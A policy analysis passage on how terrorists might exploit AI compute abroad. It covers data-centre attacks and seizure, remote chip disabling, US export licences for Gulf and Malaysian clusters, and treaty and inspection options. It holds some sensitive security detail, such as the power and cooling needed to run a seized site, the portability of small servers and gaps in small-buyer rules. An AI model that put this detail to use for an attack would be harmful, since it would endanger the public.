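States have armed many terrorist groups, but there is no confirmed case of a state giving a group a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Libya shipped the Provisional IRA tonnes of guns and Semtex explosive in the mid-1980s while building a chemical weapons plant, but it is not known to have sent any chemical weapons. Syria had a large chemical arsenal and close ties to Hezbollah for decades, but no transfer of chemical weapons to the group has been confirmed.

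Fear of retaliation is one reason states don't give nuclear weapons to terrorists. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that investigators identified the culprits in 36 of 37 terrorist attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press argue that any state sponsor would then be easy to find, because few terrorist groups have state sponsors and those that do usually have only one or two.

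A sponsor also loses control of whatever it hands over. The group might attack a target the sponsor wanted left alone, sell the weapon or turn on the sponsor. Sponsors rarely need to take this risk, because rockets, drones and money already let a group hurt the sponsor's enemies.

Help from AI would be easier to deny than the supply of a weapon. Debris from a nuclear device can point to its source, and scientists can compare a biological agent with known strains, but a conversation with a model leaves nothing at the scene of an attack. An official could pass on a few answers, a login or a drive with a model on it, and later claim to know nothing about it.

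But Lieber and Press's argument depends mostly on the relationship between the group and its sponsor. If a group that depended on Iranian money used a nerve agent, its victims would suspect Iran whether or not they could prove that a chatbot had helped. AI assistance is also less useful than a finished weapon, since the group would still have to make one. A sponsor that wanted the group to succeed could send chemists. Because AI assistance is easier to deny, a sponsor is somewhat more likely to provide it than to hand over a weapon, but it is considerably less dangerous.

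Individuals in a host state might help terrorists without their government's approval. In August 2001, two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and talked about nuclear weapons. They could offer only advice because Pakistan kept its fissile material under guard. A sympathetic official with access to an unreleased AI model, however, could copy the entire model, which would be a form of insider theft.

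Most governments that the United States accuses of sponsoring terrorism are under embargo and have no large American-supplied clusters. The UAE is a host country, but UN experts reported in January 2024 that there was credible evidence it had armed the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the US government later accused of genocide. The UAE denies this. The militia has no known interest in CBRN weapons and has fought effectively with conventional arms. Still, a government with a good record against Hamas or Hezbollah may treat armed groups it favours differently.

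### Destroying a data centre

At the start of March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another damaged a site in Bahrain when it came down nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of buildings, called availability zones, so that customers can keep working if one fails. In the UAE, the strikes impaired two of the three zones at once. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. Later that month, drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again.

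Attacks like these are a terrorism risk in their own right, and not only in the Gulf. In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who was trying to buy explosives to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, which he hoped would cut off much of the internet. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. Larger and more concentrated data centres are more tempting targets because one attack can stop hospitals, banks and government offices from working.

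Attacks on data centres destroy computing power without giving anyone access to it. They could help a thief steal model weights only if the drives holding the weights survived intact and guards had abandoned the building. Encrypting the drives and storing the keys elsewhere would mostly prevent such theft.

### Capturing one that works

An armed group that captured a 100-megawatt AI data centre intact and wanted to use it would first have to keep the power on. The utility can cut the supply from outside, and most sites store only enough diesel for a day or two. At full load the generators would burn about 25,000 litres an hour, so the group would need most of a road tanker's load delivered every hour, through any siege by the army.

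The newest AI chips also depend on pumped liquid cooling. If the pumps stop, the chips automatically shut down within minutes to avoid damage. Keeping pumps, transformers and network equipment running takes specialised staff, many of whom would have fled. Whoever seized the site could force the remaining staff to work, but would struggle to tell sabotage from an accidental fault.

Attackers who seized a data centre would still need to log in. The operator can cancel passwords and withdraw encryption keys remotely, even from another country, and a restart clears any model held in the chips' memory. Engineers with physical access and plenty of time could probably wipe some of the machines and install their own software. They would not need an internet connection if they had brought an open-weight model with them, but they could have run that model on a single server without seizing the data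 centre.

A quick robbery makes more sense. An older server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws around 10 kilowatts, so a few people could carry one to a van and power it from a modest generator. Newer racks are much harder to use elsewhere, because each weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling and more than 100 kilowatts. But robbery, unlike buying a server, brings the police.

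Capturing a data centre becomes more realistic if a group holds territory for years. After Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, it used the university's laboratories in its chemical weapons work. It also controlled hospital equipment containing radioactive cobalt-60, which it seems never to have used. A group in that position might have the time, electricity and captive engineers to run part of a data centre. No city with a major AI cluster currently looks likely to be captured and held as Mosul was.

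A coup or revolution is a more plausible way for a large site to change hands in working order. The new government would inherit the utility, the police and most of the staff. It might be hostile to the United States or friendly to armed groups, and it could run the site for as long as spare parts lasted.

### Switching chips off from a distance

Remote disabling could be useful against a hostile government. The simplest version is a command to stop the chips, but anyone who seizes the site can block it by disconnecting the site from the network. A better design would have each chip stop unless it regularly received a new signed permission, so chips at a disconnected site would stop when their last permission expired. The chip requirements that Rehman quotes from the Chip Security Act cover verification and reports of tampering, but not this kind of shutdown.

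Nvidia has strongly opposed such features. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers and hostile states to exploit. He has a point. Someone who stole the signing keys might be able to stop chips in hospitals and banks around the world, and a fault in the permission system could stop them by accident. Host governments would also dislike paying billions of dollars for machines that the US government could turn off. Operators can already get part of the benefit by keeping encryption keys and administrator accounts outside the host country. This protects their models and data, but someone who can rebuild the hardware's software could still use it.

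Adding an off switch to new AI chips would do little to stop a terrorist group, which might want only a few servers, because the millions of chips already in use don't have one. The group could run today's open-weight models on those chips for as long as the hardware lasted.

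## Export licences and agreements with host governments

A government that controls AI chip exports can block them or attach conditions. American companies design most of the chips in the large overseas clusters, so in practice this power belongs mainly to the United States. Since 2024 the US government has used it in several quite different ways, nearly always with China in mind.

### How a licence binds a data centre abroad

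An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, and BIS can attach conditions to it. If the recipient breaks them, BIS can revoke the licence, refuse the next one or blacklist the company. BIS also keeps some authority over chips that have already arrived, because American export law follows an item abroad. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone who knows that an item has been or will be involved in a violation from dealing with it. A data centre that broke its licence conditions might therefore struggle to get repairs or spare parts, but its servers would keep running in the meantime.

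BIS can't attach conditions to a chip export that doesn't need a licence. This was the case for Malaysia until November 2026. BIS explained in the Federal Register that after May 2025 it enforced the chip licence requirement only for some of the countries in Group D, which doesn't include Malaysia, and for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A Malaysian company could import thousands of chips without promising the US government anything, while G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia waited months for licences. Malaysia filled part of the gap in July 2025, when it began to require a permit to re-export American AI chips, but the permit doesn't affect who rents the chips that stay in the country.

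### The October 2024 programme

The first American scheme specifically for overseas data centres let an operator apply once for approval and then receive chips without a licence for each shipment. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), operators had to explain how they guarded each building, vetted their staff and decided who could log in. Cloud providers had to describe how they managed their tenants' identities and access. Applicants also had to state how much compute each use required and disclose any dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists.

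Approved operators would then report to BIS every six months on their stock of chips, their use of the compute, and their customers. They could not transfer chips to another company in the same country, and US officials could visit to check for misuse as well as diversion. The host government also had to approach the Commerce and State Departments itself to give assurances about safe and secure use, though BIS left the content of those assurances to negotiation.

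Of the chip rules that BIS has adopted, this one comes closest to covering a small, anonymous customer. BIS set no minimum customer size for the list, so a person renting a single server should have appeared on it, which would have given investigators a name to look up. But BIS did not ask for proof that the names were real, and a reseller with 500 clients could have appeared as one entry. BIS's example conditions also concerned "entities or countries of concern", which would not describe an unknown front company in Kenya.

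There seems to be no public record of a data centre completing the process before BIS reorganised the scheme three months later.

### Country tiers and chip caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided the world into three tiers. Companies could ship chips fairly freely to 18 trusted places, while exports to arms-embargoed countries remained blocked. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, fell into a middle tier with a cap on how much compute each could import.

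The standard cap per country for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security. One Malaysian site, DayOne Nusajaya, now has more than five times the standard cap.

Approved operators could exceed the caps. BIS offered two kinds of data centre approval. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that "universal" approval let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. They could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country, and American companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. "National" approval was for companies based in middle-tier countries. Each could install up to roughly 320,000 H100s in a country by the end of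 2027 if it met strict security standards.

The caps would have kept most of the largest clusters, and probably most unreleased frontier models, in the trusted countries, but they would have done almost nothing to stop a small buyer. The exemption for small orders covered about 1,700 H100s per recipient each year, and the recipient could split them over any number of shipments, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. A terrorist front company could have bought eight chips without the purchase counting against its country's cap and without meeting any security standard.

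Companies never had to comply with these rules, because BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce them. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that some of the security standards for approved operators would not have applied until January 2026. The government first promised a replacement, but Morgan Lewis reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that it no longer planned one.

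### The November 2025 licences

After the United States dropped the Diffusion Rule, chips going to the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed an export licence under rules from 2023. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It has not published those requirements in full, so outsiders can't tell whether either company has to identify all its customers.

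At Nvidia's published speeds, 35,000 Blackwells have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1.26 billion, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. Each approval was about 1.6 times the standard cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country over three years, but much less than the companies wanted. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year and that Humain had announced 600,000 over three years.

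Just Security attributes the slow pace to pressure on the UAE to make its promised investments and to doubts within the US government, including about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. It also notes that the approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the decision. But a licence that depends on investment pledges is a poor measure of how well a company guards its chips.

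By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips. The most detailed conditions the United States has set for a Gulf-owned AI cluster had therefore applied to a small number of chips for a few months when the policy changed again.

### What the UAE rule changed

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological) and D:4 (missiles) to A:5, the group for close partners. A country in A:5 can normally get many sensitive goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which replaces individual licences with record-keeping and written assurances. BIS limited the UAE's use of this exception to approved buyers and kept a separate licence requirement, with its own exemptions, for AI chips.

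| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods under the A:5 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Eight listed American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries | No licence | Yes |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence required | No |

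The approvals for G42 and Core42 lapse automatically unless BIS announces otherwise. If the companies have not "become U.S. companies" before the approvals lapse, they must apply to stay on the list. BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, but MGX still has to apply.

The part of the rule most directly connected to chemical and biological weapons concerns goods other than chips. Removing the UAE from D:3 makes more licence exceptions available for goods that BIS controls because they could help make such weapons. The goods stay on the control list, and an exporter who can't meet the terms of an exception still needs a licence. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's own trade controls and the American export control officer posted there. It expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, which is a small loss of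 scrutiny, though any one of those reviews might have mattered.

Since the UAE left D:4, exporters no longer need a licence simply because they know that an item is for an Emirati long-range missile or drone programme, and Americans may support such programmes more freely. But one of the three parts of BIS's missile end-use rule still applies to the UAE, because it covers missiles and drones for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons worldwide.

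The controls on exports for weapons work also stayed in place. BIS wrote that approval "does not overcome" the end-use and end-user licence requirements in part 744 of its regulations. An exporter still needs a licence if it knows that a chip sent to G42 will help someone make a biological weapon, but exporters will rarely know this.

BIS also requires every "end user" of licence-free chips in the UAE to be on the approved list, but this probably does not cover people who rent the chips. BIS has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so the end user of a chip in a G42 data centre would be G42, even if many others use it remotely. The July rule also does not require G42 to check its customers, although BIS requires Chinese buyers of certain chips to check theirs.

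### Whether the United States abandoned oversight

Just Security describes the July rule as "abandoning U.S. oversight of technology transfers" and says it gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the best American AI technology. Morgan Lewis writes that the rule "does not generally ease exports of advanced computing items to the UAE". These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the rule did not make it easier for unlisted Emirati companies to get chips, but it removed the need for case-by-case permission for the companies most likely to build giant clusters.

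US officials can no longer use licences to review each large order for those companies and set security terms for it, which Just Security rightly identifies as the main loss. New chips can now reach G42 without such terms, although the terms on chips that arrived earlier presumably still apply. The article warns that this may make model weights harder to protect. That seems plausible, because the October 2024 programme and the later licences were the US government's main ways to demand a particular standard of security at a Gulf-owned site.

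But "abandoned" is too strong. Just Security mentions the promise that G42 will become an American company, but not the April 2027 expiry date or the end-use controls in part 744. The US government can ask for more when that date arrives. G42 also has a reason to keep its security procedures until then, because BIS considers a company's record when deciding whom to approve. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built such procedures for earlier licences, and expects them to influence what the US government asks of others in the region.

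BIS did not define what it means to become an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly said that American investors would own most of G42. Ownership alone might not change much, because American export and sanctions law mostly defines a company's nationality by where it is incorporated. A firm registered in Abu Dhabi with shareholders in New York would generally not count as American. If G42 re-registered in the United States, it would come under the bans on serving designated terrorists and on knowingly supporting chemical or biological weapons work. That would be a gain against terrorism, and BIS could secure it by stating before April that G42 must re-register.

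The November 2026 rule on remote access restored some of the limits removed in July. Just Security had complained that limits on Chinese customers disappeared along with the licences that contained them. The new limit, section 744.24, seems to bind G42 and the Emirati government despite their approved status, because BIS placed it in part 744 and applied it to data centres "wherever located". G42 now needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. That threshold is about 1% of the compute in a 35,000-chip shipment.

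BIS did not restore the requirements for guards, staff vetting, protection of model weights or regular reports on customers in general, and section 744.24 does not include them. BIS has therefore partly restored oversight of G42's Chinese customers, but oversight of the site and its small customers depends mostly on G42 and the Emirati authorities.

### Promises by companies and governments

A supplier can also rely on contractual promises. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed a binding agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, about the secure and responsible use of AI. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could impose financial penalties and take disputes to arbitration in London rather than rely on Emirati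 courts.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 gives Microsoft oversight work that export officials would otherwise do. Microsoft has some advantages in this role. Its engineers work with G42 every day, and its seat on the board lets it see more than an occasional inspection would. But it has also invested $1.5 billion in G42, which might make it reluctant to report a problem. Outsiders can't check how the agreement treats customers because the full text is not public. If a model were stolen, an arbitrator in London could award money but couldn't undo the theft.

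Government promises are usually vaguer. In the May 2025 framework on AI, the UAE promised to match its investment in data centres at home with investment in the United States and to strengthen its protections against diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's commitment to prevent "diversion and misuse" as a reason for the July upgrade, along with its support for the American military operation against Iran. Just Security found no sign of new security commitments in return. Almheiri (2026), *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, written by the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, argues for trusting the country, citing years of relationship-building and "a track record of trust".

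The case for relying on host governments' promises is fairly good on terrorism. A promise is most believable when the government making it would want to keep it anyway, and Emirati rulers have their own reasons to keep jihadists away from their data centres. They would give up more by keeping a promise about Chinese customers. But the known promises don't cover the tasks that would help most against a clandestine group, such as verifying who rents a single server.

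The newest multilateral promise is the San Francisco Declaration, which ten countries signed on 15 November 2026. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) presents it from the Middle East's point of view, but only three signatories, Israel, the UAE and Qatar, are in the region. The others are the United States, Australia, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia did not sign.

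*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and called for stronger enforcement of national laws that protect them. Their definition includes technology that would give hostile actors a military advantage if they stole it. This could cover model weights, and the hostile actors could include terrorists. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. None of the reported commitments requires them to inspect data centres or check customers. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains whose founding declaration is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The security working group could still draft a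 common standard for customer checks, and both Singapore and the UAE would take part.

### Restrict or supply

People who favour tight limits argue that the United States loses its leverage once the chips arrive. Just Security calls control over compute potentially one of the country's most valuable geopolitical assets, and complains that the administration gave it away for very little. Once a government has its chips, it can take on customers it promised to avoid, and the supplier can then only protest or cut off future shipments.

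The supplier's remaining leverage depends on how many more chips the buyer wants. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 would use about 100 megawatts, or 2% of the capacity of the 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Chips also become uncompetitive within a few years. A host with large ambitions therefore stays dependent for a long time, but this gives the supplier leverage only if it is willing to refuse further sales. The July rule made refusal harder because G42 does not have to ask for approval until April 2027, though BIS can change its own rules.

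Refusing to send a country the next 100,000 chips would not make it harder for a terrorist group to get the few it needs, because the first shipment already contains enough, and so does the second-hand market. But operators have to check customers and secure their sites every day, and the prospect of more chips gives them a good reason to keep doing so. Suppliers can therefore use their leverage against terrorism by pressing for these measures. So far the United States seems to have used its leverage mostly for demands about China and investment.

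Tight limits are more justified for the weights of frontier models, because nobody can steal an unreleased model from a site that never receives it. But BIS no longer controls the export of weights, so an American company with approved status in the UAE can serve its best model from there.

People who favour exports answer that a buyer refused by the US will turn to China, whose systems come with no American conditions. The US government takes this possibility seriously. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports on a draft letter warning 35 partner countries that they cannot also join China's rival AI framework.

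The threat has been weaker in practice than in speeches. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but the minister's office withdrew the statement within a day or so. A month later Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Chinese factories have probably increased production since, but Chinese companies have kept smuggling Nvidia chips, which suggests that China still has few of its own to spare. Refusal may not even determine how much the Gulf builds. Just Security estimates that modest war costs (a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs and extra insurance) would push the returns on a UAE data centre below those on an American one.

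The supply argument is also weaker on terrorism than on influence. If Saudi Arabia filled a data centre with Huawei chips, Saudi police would still be responsible for the area, and the government would still want to keep extremists out. The Chinese government wouldn't want to help extremists either. Chinese law requires internet companies in China to verify their users' identities, although it wouldn't necessarily bind a Saudi operator. The United States would lose its right to inspect the site and demand records, but this would matter only to the extent that it would have used those rights against small customers, and the July rule did not provide for that.

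The choice of supplier could also affect which models ordinary users get by default, and the best Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests. But a determined attacker can also run those models on rented Nvidia chips.

Neither refusing chips nor supplying them reduces the risk of terrorism much by itself. Supplying them with a duty to identify every customer would probably do more good than refusing, because a refusal leaves the same customer free to rent from somebody else. The July 2026 supply terms do not include that duty, at least until April.

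### Resolution 1540

All of these arrangements depend on what one supplier chooses to ask for. The main international duty comes from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. The Council adopted it in April 2004, after investigators exposed a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. In October 2003, Western governments had diverted a ship that was taking centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts came from a factory in Malaysia and had travelled through Dubai. The factory's owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

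The parallel with AI chips is fairly close. A legitimate company in a country with working institutions supplied a dangerous buyer through intermediaries because nobody asked enough questions. The UAE and Malaysia have since passed much stronger export control laws.

The resolution places three main duties on states. They must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must have and enforce laws that forbid such attempts, including helping or financing them. They must also keep proper control over "related materials" through physical protection, border checks and export controls.

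The first two duties apply to computing power, but only when the supplier knows about the misuse. A government that gave a terrorist group access to a cluster for work on a nerve agent would breach the first duty. A state whose law let a cloud provider knowingly do the same would breach the second. Neither duty clearly requires providers to find out who their customers are.

The third duty covers "related materials", which the resolution defines broadly as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that appear in the relevant treaties and arrangements or on national control lists. Advanced AI chips are on the American control list, and BIS has argued that they could help design weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer could therefore argue that states must guard them. But the resolution does not state that every country must guard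 an item that one country lists, and the Security Council committee that oversees it has not publicly adopted that reading. It would also be strange to apply the duty to every gaming company with a rack of H100s.

Even a clear duty might change little, because the committee collects national reports and helps states find assistance but can't inspect anyone. Nearly twenty years after the resolution, Albright and colleagues found only 76 countries with comprehensive export laws. The resolution also leaves out radiological weapons. In 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate until 2032 and encouraged states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology, which gives a government that wants to raise AI a clear basis for doing so.

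### The Australia Group and other control lists

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the European Union, founded in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment and control their export under national law, but their commitments to the group are not legally binding. Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, which has left the US export-control country group D:3, are not members, though non-members can adopt the lists.

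The lists don't include AI chips, and a general-purpose chip would fit them badly. But in recent years the group added software for machines that assemble DNA, if it can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. This is the closest existing control to one on biological design models. It would make sense for members to add the most dangerous of these models too, because the group already has the biological expertise to identify them. However, its controls on software and technology generally exempt what is already public, so they would not cover open-weight models.

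The Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods has long covered some high-performance computers. But it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so the United States has put its AI chip controls in place without it.

### Inspection on the nuclear model

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and enforce security standards. Earlier that year the researcher Yonadav Shavit had worked out a more technical version. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check the saved weights against that record.

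Compute can be monitored somewhat like nuclear material because only a few companies make the chips, large clusters are hard to hide, and inspectors can count machines much as they weigh uranium. Governments are also used to such monitoring in nuclear agreements. Under its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE accepted international inspections, and the US government may demand the return of what it supplied if the UAE breaks its main commitments. No known agreement on chip exports has terms this strict.

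The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails for terrorism because a terrorist would need so few chips. IAEA inspectors try to detect whether a state has diverted about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly what a first bomb might take. The equivalent amount for a frontier training run would be tens of thousands of chips, which inspectors could reasonably hope to find. For a terrorist running an open-weight model, it would be about eight chips, out of a worldwide stock equivalent to more than 17 million H100s. Altman and his colleagues wanted to exempt models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, and Shavit's method was designed to detect large training runs, so neither proposal was meant to catch someone asking an existing model questions.

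Nuclear inspections also exist mainly to check that governments are not turning civilian material into weapons. Protecting the material from thieves is the state's own job. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a closer precedent for preventing terrorism. An amendment adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016 requires the countries that accept it to guard such material at home as well as in transit. The IAEA sends foreign experts, at a government's invitation, to review a site's guards, access rules and protection against disloyal staff.

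Reviews of that kind could suit data centres that hold unreleased frontier models. They would test site security directly, the host government would keep control of its territory, and a few dozen sites would be manageable. They wouldn't identify customers at a small reseller, and they would have to be run without revealing to the host's intelligence service how the weights are protected. No UN or treaty body currently carries out such reviews for AI. The nearest equivalent is a visit from BIS, which in recent years has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad to cover all controlled American goods.
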